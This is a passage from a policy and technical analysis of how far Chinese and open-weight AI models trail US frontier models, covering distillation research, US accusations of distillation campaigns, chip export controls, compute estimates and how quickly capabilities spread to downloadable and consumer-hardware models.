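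Since then, teachers have begun to write out long chains of reasoning, developers have collected far more text, and many add reinforcement learning afterwards. The models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 show how much a student can now learn. Epoch lists their scores on MATH (a set of competition problems), the harder AIME, and GPQA. The brackets give R1's odds ratio over each student, calculated from those scores.

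| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 94.3% (2.2) | 72.6% (1.5) | 62.1% (1.5) |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 93.9% (2.3) | 69.7% (1.7) | 59.1% (1.7) |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 92.8% (2.8) | 55.5% (3.2) | 49.1% (2.6) |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% (6.9) | 28.9% (9.7) | 33.8% (4.9) |

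Measured in points, every student falls further behind on AIME than on MATH, and the smallest student's gap grows from 13 points to 51. Measured in odds, the gap shrinks for the two larger students and grows for the two smaller ones. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so neither change is reliable. The results don't show that distillation fails on harder mathematics, at least for students of reasonable size.

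Knowledge seems harder to pass on to a small model. GPQA's multiple-choice format hides part of the gap because models can guess correctly. If they guess at random among the four options whenever they don't know, R1 knows the answer to about 62% of the questions and the smallest student to about 12%. Correcting for guessing raises the odds ratio between them from 4.9 to 12. For the largest student, the same correction raises the ratio only from 1.5 to 1.7.

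Developers may be able to improve a student model without the teacher's answers to hard problems. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given each token. The paper compared three sets of 25,000 mathematics problems: ones the teacher solved in all four attempts, ones it never solved, and a random selection. The students ended up almost equally accurate whichever set they trained on, and even grade-school problems produced most of the gain. The paper concludes that the student learns the teacher's reasoning behaviour rather than its answers.

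That result may not apply to a company copying a rival's closed model, because customers usually receive text, not the full probabilities. It also compares students with one another, so it doesn't show whether they fall further behind the teacher on harder tests.

*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) hypothesizes that distillation transfers skills incompletely partly because it treats two kinds of problem alike. The paper distinguishes them by sampling eight answers to each training problem from both the teacher and the student. If the teacher sometimes succeeds and the student never does, the student has a "knowledge gap" and must learn choices it doesn't make on its own. If the student sometimes succeeds, but less often than the teacher, it has a "precision gap" and must make its existing good choices more often.

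The distinction resembles the one in METR's data between tasks a trailing model never solves and tasks it might solve on a retry. Eight samples can make this distinction only roughly, since a student with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight 43% of the time.

Distilled models may also be worse at matching the length of their reasoning to a problem's difficulty. People take longer on harder problems, and R1 similarly writes more tokens on them. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that the correlation between human response times and the length of a model's reasoning was 0.64 for R1 but 0.34 for models distilled from it. A distilled model that reasons too briefly on hard problems would lose the most accuracy on those problems, although a weaker correlation doesn't by itself mean more wrong answers.

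### Long chains of action

Distillation from collected transcripts has a particular weakness on long tasks. The transcripts show situations the teacher got into, so a student that makes a mistake the teacher would not have made may end up in a situation its training data does not cover.

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. On average, it spends about half a step off course in a 10-step task and about 37 steps off course in a 100-step task. A task ten times as long has about 70 times as many steps off course. If the student recovered immediately from every mistake, there would be only ten times as many.

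On-policy distillation, in which a teacher corrects the student's own attempts, should help the student learn from its mistakes, but the correction can fail if the teacher is too far ahead. *SOD* (2026) trained very small models to use tools. With ordinary on-policy distillation, a student with 0.6 billion parameters did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. The paper attributes this to the teacher's guidance becoming less reliable as the student's behaviour moves further from the teacher's. When the weight of the guidance was adjusted at each step, the student did better with the larger teacher.

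The benefit of distillation also depends on the task. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared students of a 14-billion-parameter teacher with students of a 72-billion-parameter teacher. On some reasoning tasks, at least one student scored lower after distillation than before. On a test of formal fallacies, the stronger teacher's students had no consistent advantage, even though that teacher did much better on the test than the weaker one.

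These experiments give a reason to expect distilled models to fall further behind on long tasks, but they use small students and don't compare short tasks with long ones. Trailing developers also train their models on much more than transcripts, so the rest of that training may remove any weakness distillation leaves.

### How much of the gap distillation closes

For a developer with a tenth of a leading company's computing power, Epoch weakly guesses that distillation narrows the gap several-fold but does not close it. If "several" means three to five, the developer would do as well as one with 30% to 50% of the leader's computing power. This is an informed guess, but it is the best published answer.

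The evidence for this guess is uneven. On MATH, models distilled from R1 matched models pretrained with orders of magnitude more computing power, but on GPQA the saving was only several-fold. Ai2's open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Epoch treats this as an upper limit on the gain from distillation, because Olmo 3's training also used other methods. Small models from the leading companies also suggest a several-fold saving, although they recall fewer facts.

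Distillation cannot remove the whole lag, because developers can't train a student model on another model's outputs until they have access to that model. Leading companies can also keep their strongest models private or sell them only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

A developer could measure the effect of distillation by training one model twice, with and without a rival's outputs, and testing both versions on tasks of several difficulties and lengths, but the companies best placed to do this have little reason to publish the result.

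### The accusations

Anthropic has published the most specific accusations. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, collects the figures. The last column below is only a rough guide because it applies Epoch's estimate for MiniMax, about 7,700 tokens per exchange, to the other three companies.

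| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities that Anthropic says it targeted | Tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers | 1 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, operating a computer | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use | 100 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 220 billion |

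Three of the four estimates far exceed the 4 billion tokens that can be enough to distill R1. The targets are mostly long, many-step tasks, on which trailing models might otherwise fall furthest behind. DeepSeek's total is small, but answers used for grading could have a disproportionately large effect.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and patterns of use, and that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic has not published the underlying records. It competes with these developers and supports export controls on chips, and it argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

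In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies of distilling frontier models: the four Anthropic had named, plus StepFun and Z.ai. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 and that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They also say the Chinese government was probably aware, but SecureWorld notes that they offer no direct evidence of state direction.

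The agencies say that data from DeepSeek's distillation campaign helped train its V3 and R1 models. But many of the American models they list, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after the original R1, so data from those models can only have gone into later DeepSeek versions.

The claim about Kimi K3 could be true, but Moonshot would have had little time. Claude Fable 5 was on public leaderboards by mid-June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. A month might be enough to collect answers and use them in the last stages of training, but those answers can't have shaped the whole model.

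In late September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, as Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. OpenAI had noticed suspicious activity from 1 July and counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users at its peak on 24 and 25 July. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence for this. The peak came after Kimi K3 was announced and amounted to less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic had attributed to Moonshot, so this episode explains little of Kimi K3's performance.

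### The replies

According to The Slop News, a minor news site, DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on data crawled from the web and did not intentionally use text generated by OpenAI's models. Some accidental distillation could still have happened, because the web contains many answers that people have copied from chatbots.

Responding to the claims about Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the response as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. After the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the Chinese state-run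 Global Times.

Some of the criticism comes from outside China's government. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some credited Kimi K3's technical innovations instead. According to Caixin Global (2026), Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter in July that defended distillation as an essential technique and urged policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorized data collection. The signatories have commercial reasons to want open models and few restrictions. American developers also borrow from Chinese labs by building products on their open-weight models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

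Few of these replies address the account data, and the accusers have not released enough of it for outsiders to check. SCSP stresses that the counts come from the companies and that benchmarks cannot distinguish gains due to distillation from a developer's own progress. Given the detail in Anthropic's account, it seems likely that some Chinese developers collected model outputs on a large scale, but how much this improved any particular model is unknown.

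Kratsios argued in April that distilled models might not keep their abilities as American companies get better at blocking collection. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tightened their controls. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier on release than Kimi K3 had been, so the lag on public tests did not grow that autumn. Either distillation matters less than Kratsios thinks, or the new controls did not stop it.

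### Did filtered answers cause Kimi K3's weakness?

Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but never reached the most severe level on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the difference. If Moonshot trained the model mostly on Claude's answers, its training data would contain plenty of programming but few advanced exploits, because Anthropic's filters block requests for them. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured skills that Moonshot could hardly have acquired through distillation.

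This would explain why Kimi K3's gap was so uneven. It would also mean that a company's safeguards both stop misuse by its own customers and slow the spread of dangerous skills.

Z.ai's models are the best available check, because US agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling American models too. GLM-5.2 never reached the top level of ExploitBench either, but GLM-5.3 did after training on cyber tasks. A developer that distills from filtered answers can therefore still give its models the skill by training them for it directly.

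A simpler explanation for Kimi K3's result is that Moonshot had not given it enough practice on exploits. A model can lack this skill without being distilled from a filtered rival. In the Japanese tests, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the top level on only one flaw, though its own safeguards may have limited it. The filter may still have contributed to Kimi K3's result, since unfiltered answers would have been a cheaper way to teach the skill.

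A proper test would be to train two copies of one open-weight model on a teacher's programming answers, include exploit-related answers for only one copy, and then run both on ExploitBench. If filtering is the cause, a distilled model should be unusually weak on the blocked topics and about as good as its teacher on the rest. Evaluators could also look for this pattern in biology, where the leading companies filter answers too.

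### Practice tasks that trailing developers can buy

Lambert, who has worked on Ai2's Olmo models, thinks the debate puts too much weight on distillation. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) instead emphasizes reinforcement-learning environments. These are simulated settings, such as a software project with a bug to fix, in which a model can attempt a task and a program can check the result.

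Leading US companies pay suppliers enormous sums for new environments, and developers a little behind them, often Chinese, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. According to Lambert, these developers can keep up wherever someone can build an environment that mirrors a popular benchmark. Coding suits this approach because GitHub holds huge amounts of public code and tests can check a program automatically.

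Lambert expects trailing developers to struggle as the leaders move to specialized work such as accounting, law and healthcare. Data in these fields is more private, and the tasks require more expertise and often connections to existing business software. On this view, the gap depends less on how difficult a task is than on how recently the leaders began training for it. A trailing model might do better on a hard programming problem than on a fairly easy accounting one.

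Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, open-weight models' poor results on the private PortBench and GLM-5.3's quick gains on ExploitBench all fit this argument. Few developers are likely to have bought practice tasks for assembling IKEA furniture from photos, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of this skill, compared with an average of four months on its main index that spring.

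None of this directly tests the prediction about professional work, and Lambert says there is very limited evidence on the newer domains. Difficulty and novelty also tend to go together, since leaders usually move to new kinds of work once the old tests become too easy. The same argument fits the cycles Cloutier and colleagues describe, in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new method and others reverse-engineer it. Cloutier and colleagues expect others to catch up faster over time, while Lambert expects the leaders to keep moving to new kinds of work.

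In February, Lambert (2026) predicted in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the best open models would most likely stay six to nine months behind. Most public tests have since shown a shorter lag, but the WeirdML team estimates a lag of eight to ten months on private tests. Lambert also argues that distillation from the strongest closed models explains much of the catching up so far, but that it matters less as training relies more on reinforcement learning, because a model then learns more from its own attempts than from a teacher.

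Distillation and bought environments overlap more than this contrast implies, since a strong model can write the practice tasks and grade the attempts. However, the student model has to generate its own attempts, often many per task, which takes computing power. Cheap tasks are therefore most useful to developers with enough chips to train models on them.

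## Export controls and the compute gap

Chinese developers have far fewer AI chips than their American rivals, partly because of US export controls. Since October 2022, the US has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Supporters of the controls argue that the shortage of compute holds Chinese models back most on the hardest and longest tasks, because training a model for those tasks takes the most compute. But the average lag of Chinese models has not clearly grown since the controls began, and some American models, which the controls don't affect, also fall behind on the same tests.

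### How large the shortage is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so it had about as much as all of China.

Chinese companies get much of their compute by working around the controls. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit) by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. Its estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report relaying the South China Morning Post, puts the rented compute at about one million H100-equivalents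 in 2026.

Chinese chipmakers cannot fill the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 6 million, and that its flagship has a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Nvidia would therefore produce about 25 times as much compute, and they expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Huawei's recent chips each deliver half to three-quarters of the performance of an H100, so its 2026 output would equal roughly a million H100s, about as much compute as Chinese companies rent abroad.

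Lack of money is another cause of the shortage. By Epoch's count, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so they would struggle to buy as many chips even if nobody restricted sales. Data-centre capacity seems to be less of a constraint. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. The United States therefore has a little over twice China's data-centre capacity, but about seven times its AI compute. This comparison is rough because the capacity figures include data centres that do no AI work.

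### Three uses of compute

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a text. The number of operations is roughly six times the model's active parameters (the ones it uses for any one token) times the number of tokens. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer with fewer chips has to train a smaller model or use less text. This mostly hurts performance on difficult tasks, since small models hold less specialist knowledge, as the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 showed. It also hurts performance on long tasks if the smaller model makes slightly more mistakes at each step.

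Reinforcement learning is the best reason to expect a compute shortage to matter more on hard and long tasks. Suppose a model uses 10,000 tokens to attempt a short task and succeeds half the time, so it needs 20,000 tokens per success on average. On a long, hard task, it might use 5 million tokens per attempt and succeed one time in 20, so it would need 100 million tokens per success, or 5,000 times as many. Longer attempts account for a factor of 500 and the lower success rate for a factor of 10.

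codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, describes how Moonshot ran Kimi K3's practice in 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and paid for it with compute that a more efficient design had saved elsewhere. The model card *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters. If each sandbox held one attempt of 100,000 tokens, writing the attempts and training on them would take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than Kimi K2's entire pretraining. With attempts of a million tokens, it would take ten times as much.

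Developers also need compute to run finished models for customers and for their own research, where agents increasingly write code and run experiments. Long tasks use the most compute because an agent keeps rereading its history. This work depends heavily on a chip's memory and on how fast chips communicate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If the newest American chips account for most of that difference, developers who can't buy them are further behind in capacity for running agents than in raw compute.

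However, a shortage of chips for running models barely affects test results. An evaluator gives Kimi K3 a fixed token budget regardless of how many chips Moonshot has, and anyone outside China can run an open-weight model on Nvidia chips. The shortage does affect later models, because researchers with fewer chips can try fewer ideas. AI companies use most of their development compute for experiments rather than the final training run, and Epoch AI found that this also holds for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

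### Training compute of the 2026 models

Most companies keep their training compute secret, so the available figures vary in quality.

| Model | Operations in training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Epoch estimate, marked speculative |
| Kimi K2.5 | about 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Epoch estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10²⁷ | New York Times figure |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | below 10²⁶ | Anthropic statement |
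| Kimi K3 | about 10²⁵, pretraining only | calculated, assuming as many tokens as Kimi K2 |

According to Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Its estimates for an earlier pair, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, differ by a factor of ten, though the o1 figure is a guess.

Estimates for 2026 conflict on whether the frontier has pulled away in training compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra that would be about 100 times the rough estimate for Kimi K3. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). That would be at most about ten times the estimate for Kimi K3. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress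 to better algorithms rather than more compute.

The word "most" allows exceptions. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement could still be true if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10²⁶. Their lead on hard tasks is the one that most needs explaining.

If a frontier model takes only 10²⁶ operations, China has enough chips for the final training run. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that the Horinger site, probably one of the largest in China, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of its theoretical speed, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. A run of 10²⁷ would take nearly a year there, but less than four weeks at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which has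 14 times the compute. Huawei's software would probably slow the Chinese site further.

The final run is also a small part of what a leading company spends. At recent rental prices, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $200 million, while Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026. The rest paid for experiments, reinforcement learning for other models and serving customers. A Chinese developer that could afford the final run could not match that other spending. A rival might copy a better algorithm once it becomes known, but finding the next one takes many experiments.

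### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November, many companies assumed that a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could legally rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a rule against such rentals, which it said stops companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

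The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same test applies if the data centre later switches to serving such customers. Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

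A cluster of 760 H100s is too small to train a flagship model quickly. At 40% of their theoretical speed, the chips would need about seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5. A developer could try to spread the work over many sites, but the rule counts linked data centres together.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It took effect immediately, but data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January. As of 3 December, Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

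There are early signs that the rule is having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to coverage of Asian data centres looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. B300 rental prices fell 7% between the end of October and late November, although they can fall for other reasons.

### What longer gaps between releases would do

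Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute would stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Such sources may have reasons to exaggerate, since Chinese companies want the rule softened and American officials want it to look effective.

If the forecast is right, the average lag will grow even if each new model is as competitive at release as before. Kimi K3 was about three months behind the frontier when its weights came out. A developer that starts three months behind and releases a model every six months is nine months behind just before its next release, and six months behind on average. With a release every twelve months, those figures rise to 15 and nine. Other Chinese developers would release models in some of these intervals, but the rule affects them too. Ahmed (2026) likewise reports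 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

If the frontier's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, three extra months of lag would shorten a trailing model's horizon by about 44% relative to the frontier's. But slower releases add the same number of months on easy and hard tasks. The gap would widen with difficulty only if the trailing developer also cut back on the most expensive training.

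Factors other than export controls are also slowing releases. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the compute rule could push the launch into 2027. Any widening of the gap that winter will therefore have at least two possible causes.

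### The case for the controls

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considers it virtually impossible for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia's output. It opposed looser controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, estimating that three million of them would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Some Chinese researchers also see compute as the main obstacle. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Tang Jie of Z.ai has suggested that the gap with the United States may be widening.

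Epoch, which takes no position on export controls, gives another reason to expect the gap to widen further in the future. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers, so its lead can grow even if its compute advantage stays the same.

If this side is right, Chinese models should be close on short, popular tests and further behind on long or very difficult ones, and the difference should grow as American companies build larger data centres. Several measurements fit the first prediction. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short hacking exercises and nearly seven months behind on its simulated network. An unofficial estimate by scaling01 of Kimi K3's Epoch index score put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, in preliminary FrontierMath results. But each comparison involves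 only one model, and Epoch's own FrontierMath tables do not list Kimi K3.

The compute gap could also explain the steady average lag, though critics cite that steadiness as evidence that the export controls have failed. Epoch weakly guesses that the compute gap has hardly changed over the years, and a constant compute gap should produce a roughly constant lag.

### The case against

Critics answer that Chinese developers have learned to build capable models with less compute. Moonshot says on its Kimi website that Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model released in late November, matches models with two to three trillion parameters.

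These are the companies' own figures, and efficiency narrows the gap only if trailing developers improve faster than leading ones, which seems doubtful. American companies can read the papers that Moonshot and DeepSeek publish, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other developers. Kimi K3 beats Claude Opus 4.8 on many tests, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, while scaling01 infers that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion.

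Critics also point to domestic chips. GLM models can run on them, but running a model is much less demanding than training one. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Still, developers that can train on domestic chips at a higher cost fall behind more slowly than they would if they could not train at all.

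On this view, the remaining gaps should reflect which skills developers have chosen to train, and each gap should close once developers turn to that skill, however hard it is. The best example is GLM-5.3, which made its large gains on ExploitBench, including the hardest step, despite the chip shortage. Kimi K3 also matched Claude Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, a skill that directly saves compute.

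American models complicate the supporters' explanation. Amazon can buy any chip it wants, yet its open-weight Ergo was further behind the frontier at release than Kimi K3. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini shared most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weaknesses on CAISI's tests. This fits the idea that scale matters more on some tests than on others, but it doesn't show that export controls caused the similar pattern in Chinese models.

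### Cheap models and their users

Some critics think the capability gap is the wrong measure of success. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Chinese models were among the most popular in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. Epoch cautions that this is misleading because most Claude users probably don't go through OpenRouter.

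Export controls can do little about this kind of success, because customers in Europe or America can download the weights and run them on American chips. A shortage of compute might even help open models. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects scarcity to raise the price of frontier access and push everyday users to cheaper, smaller models.

A trailing model can be widely used even if the gap grows on harder tasks. Most everyday requests are probably easy enough that frontier and trailing models both nearly always complete them, and many customers will then choose the cheaper model. Customers with difficult projects have more reason to pay for the stronger one, which may be part of why OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much as China's leading AI companies. That revenue pays for chips, so the developer of a popular open model may still be short of compute.

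### How 2027 could settle part of the dispute

The new rule is close to an experiment because it should reduce Chinese developers' compute from February while leaving Amazon and other American open-weight developers unaffected. If limited compute holds Chinese models back on demanding work, their lag should grow relative to the American open-weight models, and more on long simulated attacks and multi-hour software projects than on short exercises. If the lag grows equally on all these tasks, slower releases are the likelier explanation. If it doesn't grow at all, either compute matters less than supporters think or Chinese companies have found other ways to get it. Better defences against distillation complicate the comparison, because they probably affect Chinese developers most.

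## How soon a frontier capability reaches everyone else

A new capability usually spreads in three stages. First a second closed developer matches it, then someone publishes a downloadable model that has it, and finally such a model runs on hardware ordinary people own. Recent estimates are three or four months for the first stage and four to ten months for the second. Estimates for the third range from six months to more than two years. Most of these figures come from short tests, so they may be too low for long or very hard tasks.

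### A second closed developer

The scores and release dates in Epoch AI's capabilities index show how long each of OpenAI's leading models went unmatched by any other developer of closed models.

| OpenAI model | Released | First rival closed model with at least the same score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 11.6 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.7 months |
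| o3 | April 2025 | Grok 4 | 2.8 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 months |

Some of these dates depend on small differences in score. Grok 4, for example, beat o3 by less than a point, and their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. By November 2026, two companies shared the lead on Epoch AI's index, with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Companies whose models perform equally well on average can still differ on a hard skill. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, and AISI counts them among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. But in July, CAISI found Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

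### A downloadable model

The best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier on Epoch's general index, six to seven on its cyber index and eight to ten on private tests. Open-weight models sometimes catch up before a second closed developer does. In Epoch's table, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 passed OpenAI's o1-mini in January 2025, a month before any rival closed model did.

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months on long software tasks, which means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. It also found that open-weight horizons double every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

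That seems too optimistic. The ratio in METR's own 2025 results was about three, and other estimates of the frontier's doubling time are shorter than 5.5 months. If the frontier's doubling time is 3.6 months, open-weight models are improving more slowly than closed ones and never catch up.

### Ordinary hardware

Few people can run the best downloadable models themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, they would take up about 1,400 gigabytes, while a top gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Most people therefore can't run a model with this ability on their own computers until someone builds a much smaller one.

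In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 in December 2024, and less than eight months later a small Qwen3 model scored 53. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

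Epoch's list of its work on open-weight models includes no update to this finding, but Mozilla published some newer evidence in September 2026. It reported that the best model that fits on one graphics card was 23 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, the best that fits on a single server was 10 points below, and the best open-weight model of any size was 3 points below. Points don't convert directly into months, but these gaps suggest that small models were much further behind than large open-weight ones.

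Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that in about 18 months, around the end of 2027, a single RTX 5090 gaming card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so the forecast implies that this level of capability will take about two years to get from the frontier to a gaming card.

Models that run on phones are further behind. The investor Tunguz reports that a Gemma 4 model small enough for a phone matched GPT-4o on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, after 23 months. The result doesn't show that the phone model can handle long projects.

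### The falling price

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

The cost of reaching a level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. Mozilla finds that the cheapest model of GPT-4's class became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months, or roughly three times a year. Mozilla's figure is probably lower partly because GPT-4's level of performance is old, and partly because Mozilla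 tracks list prices rather than the cost of reaching a score.

A lower price doesn't necessarily widen access to GPT-5.6 Luna, because it is a closed model and OpenAI still decides who may use it and for what. Lower prices also help closed companies compete with open models. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten frontier companies less than it seems, because those companies' own models are getting cheaper too.

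For attackers, access may matter more than price. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra solution of AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168 in computing. A 13-fold fall in price would cut that to $13 a year later, but many attackers can already afford $168. Getting a model that can do the task and doesn't refuse is harder.

### Why efficiency also helps the leaders

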